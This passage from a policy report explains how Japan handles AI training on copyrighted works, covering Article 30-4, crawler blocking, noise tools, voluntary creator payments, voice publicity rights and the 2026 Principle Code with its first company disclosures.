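If Article 30-4 does not cover training on the 50 pictures the illustrator has put on an open website, the developer needs a licence. If it does, the illustrator can still tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, to stay away, or put the pictures behind a password. Getting around a password can be a crime under Japan's law against unauthorised computer access. A developer who respects the barrier and still wants the pictures has a reason to buy them. The Study Group hoped that a market in good training data would grow this way.

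According to the Interim Report, the New York Times, the Financial Times and the Guardian already blocked AI crawlers while selling databases of their articles for analysis, and the German publisher Axel Springer blocked them too but licensed its articles to OpenAI.

The arrangement depends on developers respecting barriers that the law mostly does not enforce. The group therefore listed what it expected of everyone involved, and warned that meeting these expectations would not in itself make anyone's conduct lawful:

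- Developers should buy training data on the market where they can, obey website operators' instructions to crawlers, keep track of where their data came from and explain how they collect it. They should also build in safeguards against reproducing training data.
- Providers, who build models into services, should consider similar safeguards, keep logs of what goes in and out, and cover intellectual property in their terms of use.
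- Users should check whether a service filters its output before they choose it. Businesses should also keep trade secrets out of their prompts.
- Rights holders who want to sell data should prepare it and negotiate contracts. Those who want to refuse should publish on platforms whose terms forbid AI training, block crawlers, or treat their pictures with protective noise.

None of this is binding, apart from duties that already existed, such as respecting passwords. It also leaves creators to do most of the work of refusing training.

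### What technology can stop

A website operator can post a file called robots.txt, which lists what named crawlers should not collect. Crawlers follow the file by custom, and some ignore it. The file does not protect copies that others post elsewhere, and an illustrator who publishes on a social network does not control that network's file. Passwords give stronger protection, but an illustrator who needs new clients has to leave some work public.

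Artists can also alter their pictures to hinder training. Glaze, from the University of Chicago, and Mist, from a Chinese team, add noise to a picture so that a model trained on it fails to learn the artist's style. The Study Group liked the direct control this gives artists, but both tools were still at the research stage in 2024. The group also warned that anyone who used noise maliciously to disrupt an AI company's business might be committing a crime. Adding noise now does not protect pictures that developers have already collected.

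Removing a picture after training is much harder. The whole collection has shaped the model, so the developer generally has to take the picture out of the data and train again. The group was unsure whether companies should have to bear the cost of retraining. Researchers had found ways to stop a model from generating a chosen concept, but these do not undo the use of a particular picture. Methods for tracing which training pictures had influenced an output were also experimental, and only developers could apply them because outsiders cannot see the data.

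Filters screen the requests made to a model or the output it produces. OpenAI designed its image generator DALL-E 3 to refuse requests for the style of a living artist, which gives artists more protection than copyright does. But filters can block lawful pictures and pass infringing ones, because they measure how alike two pictures look, while courts ask whether the pictures share creative expression.

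Labels and watermarks help people recognise AI output, but they do not help artists refuse training. Google DeepMind's SynthID hides a mark in the picture, and Adobe attaches a record of how a file was made and edited. People can remove such marks, and software for detecting unlabelled AI pictures may fail after small edits. The law has changed since the Interim Report, at least in Europe. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for EU duties to label deepfakes and some AI-written text, though these duties do not make the marks harder to remove.

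### Paying creators by contract

Some respondents to the public consultations wanted the law to guarantee payment. The Study Group saw little basis for a uniform charge on training, for two reasons. First, legislators had designed the copyright exceptions for uses that normally do owners no harm, so charging for those uses was hard to justify in theory. Second, identifying the owners of so many works was impractical. The record industry disputes the premise of the first reason, that training on songs does little damage to the market for songs. The second reason is less convincing in fields where a society such as JASRAC already collects money for its members.

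The group proposed voluntary payment instead. Under freedom of contract, a developer can agree to pay for data even if Article 30-4 would allow it to copy the works for nothing, and the agreement is valid. The group described four routes to an income:

- Rights holders can prepare good data for additional training and sell it.
- Creators can build models of their own style and sell access. The Japanese company Radius5 already offered a tool, mimic, that learned an illustrator's style from uploaded pictures, and its terms allowed people to upload only their own drawings.
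- Creators can use AI to work faster or find new ideas, and earn more from their own work.
- People who think someone has infringed their rights can sue or use mediation. In the courts' intellectual property mediation, a specialist judge sits with experienced lawyers or patent attorneys, which is usually quicker than a trial.

Only the first of these reliably involves an AI company paying for training. The last helps only people with a legal claim, and an illustrator has no such claim if a developer copied their pictures under Article 30-4.

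The group took its example of a working payment scheme from a January 2024 Nikkei story about Amana Images, a Tokyo company that sells photographs and video. Amana planned to further train an image model from the Israeli company Bria on photographs taken in Japan, so that customers could generate Japanese-looking pictures. Bria's model could identify roughly 100 to 300 training items that had contributed to each generated picture. Amana would pay part of the customer's fee to the owners of those photographs, who could keep selling them as usual.

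This avoids both of the group's objections to a general charge, because Amana had chosen to pay and already knew whose photographs it was selling. A developer that trains on the open web has no such list of owners. The payments may also be small. If 100 yen from each generated picture went to the photographers, each would receive between a third of a yen and one yen on average.

The bigger problem is bargaining power. The group acknowledged that developers may be in a stronger position than rights holders, but it advised them only to discuss the terms thoroughly and write them down clearly. That does not help an illustrator whose pictures the developer can take without asking. A newspaper with a large paywalled archive or a photo agency with well-organised files can sell access, but an individual artist with a public portfolio usually has little to withhold.

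According to the AI chapter of Program 2026, the Agency for Cultural Affairs is to use money from the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget for studies and trials of paid data supply in several fields over several years. It is then to turn the successful ones into models for others to copy. The trials may make contracts easier to arrange, but they do not give developers a new reason to sign them.

### Style, effort and voice

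Copyright protects neither style nor effort, so the Study Group looked for protection in other laws and found little. The Unfair Competition Prevention Act covers trade secrets, certain restricted data, and well-known business names and packaging, among other things, but not effort in itself.

General tort law once looked more promising. In 2005 the Intellectual Property High Court ruled for the Yomiuri newspaper against a company that had repeatedly copied its online headlines for profit while they were still fresh, and displayed them on some 20,000 websites. The court held that this unlawfully harmed an interest worth protecting, even without a copyright infringement. But in a 2011 case about a North Korean film, the Supreme Court ruled that using a work outside the Copyright Act's protection is not normally a tort. The claimant has to show harm to a legally protected interest other than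 the benefit of exploiting the work. Lawyers disagree about how far this ruling reaches, because it concerned which countries' works Japan protects. An artist who relied on tort law to protect a style would still take a considerable risk. The group suggested blocking crawlers or selling training data instead.

The right of publicity gives voices a better chance of protection. No Japanese statute creates this right, but the Supreme Court recognised it in 2012, in a case brought by the pop duo Pink Lady. A use infringes the right if its sole aim is to exploit the power of a person's name or likeness to attract customers, for example by selling the likeness itself as a product or putting it in an advertisement. A commentary by a court research official includes the voice in the protected likeness. Selling a clone of a famous voice actor's voice may therefore infringe the right.

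The right does not help people whose voices have no power to attract customers, and defendants can argue that they also had another aim. The separate right to one's image is unlikely to cover voices because courts have defined it as covering face and figure. Performers also have rights in their recorded performances, but Article 30-4 applies to those rights too, so a developer can normally train on the recordings without asking.

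In 2025 the industry ministry published a paper on how the Unfair Competition Prevention Act applies to voices and likenesses. A ministry study group on AI and civil liability also concluded that developers and providers can in some cases be liable for infringing publicity rights in a person's likeness. The unauthorised copying continued. Program 2026 assigns seven government bodies, up from five in 2024, to prepare guidelines on when an imitated voice infringes a person's rights and to keep discussing whether to legislate, possibly by amending the Unfair Competition Prevention Act. This is the clearest opening for new legislation in the program's AI chapter, but it still has no deadline.

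### From the AI Promotion Act to a code of conduct

Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The act sets a framework for encouraging AI research and use, but gives creators no new right over training. According to the law firm One Asia Lawyers' newsletter on Japanese AI law (2026), the act contains no penalties, and only one of its 28 articles is in effect addressed to businesses. In the Basic Plan on AI, adopted under the act in December 2025, the government promised more transparency, support for payments to creators, and advice for people dealing with infringement.

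The following year's program reports on two AI targets set in the 2025 program. The first was for almost all Japanese companies to use AI, and 55.2% did in the 2025 survey. The second was to increase spending on AI research, which rose 18.3% to 323.5 billion yen in fiscal 2024. Neither target measures how many creators were paid or kept their work out of training data.

The Study Group met again in October 2025 to discuss a code on transparency and intellectual property protection, now known as the Principle Code. The secretariat invited opinions on a draft from 26 December to 26 January. Its summary reports 2,161 responses, including 99 from organisations, and as in 2024 the total includes repeat submissions. Some respondents wanted a binding code, or legislation if enough companies ignored a voluntary one. Industry groups worried that the code would go too far. The Japan Association of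 New Economy, a business federation, asked which article of the AI Promotion Act it was based on. The Japan Internet Providers Association objected that the draft asked companies to describe their models' design, which it said was itself valuable intellectual property.

In April 2026 the Study Group received papers from newspaper publishers and the software industry, and then from book publishers, broadcasters and record companies. By August, officials had changed the draft code in ways that mostly suited the AI industry. They removed the December draft's reference to the EU's AI Act as one of its models, partly because the Japanese code was only soft law, as one official told the Study Group on 18 August. They also exempted many systems built for a single client using that client's data. The software industry group BSA welcomed the narrower scope and the new statement that the code did not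 demand trade secrets. But officials also deleted an exception for open-source software, which did not suit the industry.

The Headquarters published the code on 25 August 2026. *Akahata*, the Communist Party's newspaper, had already described the regulation as gutted. *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (Amber V, 2026) reported that members of the public were sceptical of the code because it was not binding.

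### What the code asks for

The code uses "comply or explain", a method borrowed from corporate governance. A company that accepts the code either follows each principle or publishes its reasons for not doing so. The code covers foreign companies if they offer their services in Japan.

| Principle | What the company should disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An outline of its models, training data, crawlers and measures to protect intellectual property | Everyone, on its website |
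| 2 | Whether its training data includes a web address that someone asks about | People taking or preparing legal action, and their lawyers |
| 3 | The same, for an address with content similar to something the model generated | The user who generated it |

Under the first principle, companies should report whether they obey robots.txt and paywalls, avoid pirate sites and have a contact point for rights holders. This puts some public pressure on them to respect a refusal. The second principle addresses a complaint from the 2024 consultation that artists cannot prove what a model was trained on. But officials explained in the text they presented a week before adoption that they did not expect companies to confirm whether an individual work was in the training data. A typical answer would tell an illustrator only whether the company had collected material from a particular website, which is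 weaker evidence. None of the principles requires payment.

Companies have considerable room to decline. They cannot say that they have no system for answering questions unless they also say when they will have one, but a reasoned statement that an answer is technically impossible counts as an explanation. According to the official notification form, the secretariat checks only that a company is in business and has published its statement, not whether the statement meets the code.

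### The first five companies

The secretariat began accepting notifications on 26 October 2026. Google, ABEJA, SB Intuitions, Truth-Science and By My Side Labs filed that day. In *Five Companies File on the First Day of the Generative AI Intellectual Property Code*, Kanehiro Akinai (2026) compared three of their statements and found that they differed most on questions about individual web addresses.

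Google declined to answer such questions. It argued that a model is not a database and does not store the addresses of its training data, that it could not reliably tell outsiders whether it had used a particular address, and that answering could expose trade secrets or security information. The first argument misses the point, since the code concerns what was in the training data, not what the model stores. The second is more serious, but it depends partly on what records a company keeps. Google did point to Google-Extended, a setting that lets website operators choose whether Google uses their content for purposes such as training.

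ABEJA, whose chief executive sat on the Study Group when it wrote the Interim Report, also declined. It said it did not hold the addresses its training datasets were collected from, and told people to search the public datasets themselves. SB Intuitions agreed to answer both rights holders and users, as far as it considered reasonable given the records it had. This suggests that a developer can give at least a limited answer.

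### Legislation at the end of 2026

In December 2026 the Principle Code was in operation but still voluntary, and the government can revise it depending on how companies respond. Program 2026 also tells officials to examine how AI services that summarise web pages should treat robots.txt. The Fair Trade Commission is to take part, so the government sees this as more than a copyright question. According to *Japan’s 2026 IP plan moves AI copyright, piracy battles into growth strategy* (Sekiguchi, 2026), the program also prepares the way for stronger civil remedies and collective enforcement of rights. Those could help creators who cannot afford to sue alone, but only if someone has infringed their rights. The program's AI chapter contains no plan to amend Article 30-4.

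The government is preparing to make the AI Promotion Act stricter, for a different reason. On 27 November, an official panel outlined a bill that would add penalties and require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The government had not yet submitted the bill to parliament. Another panel began discussing AI liability that same week.
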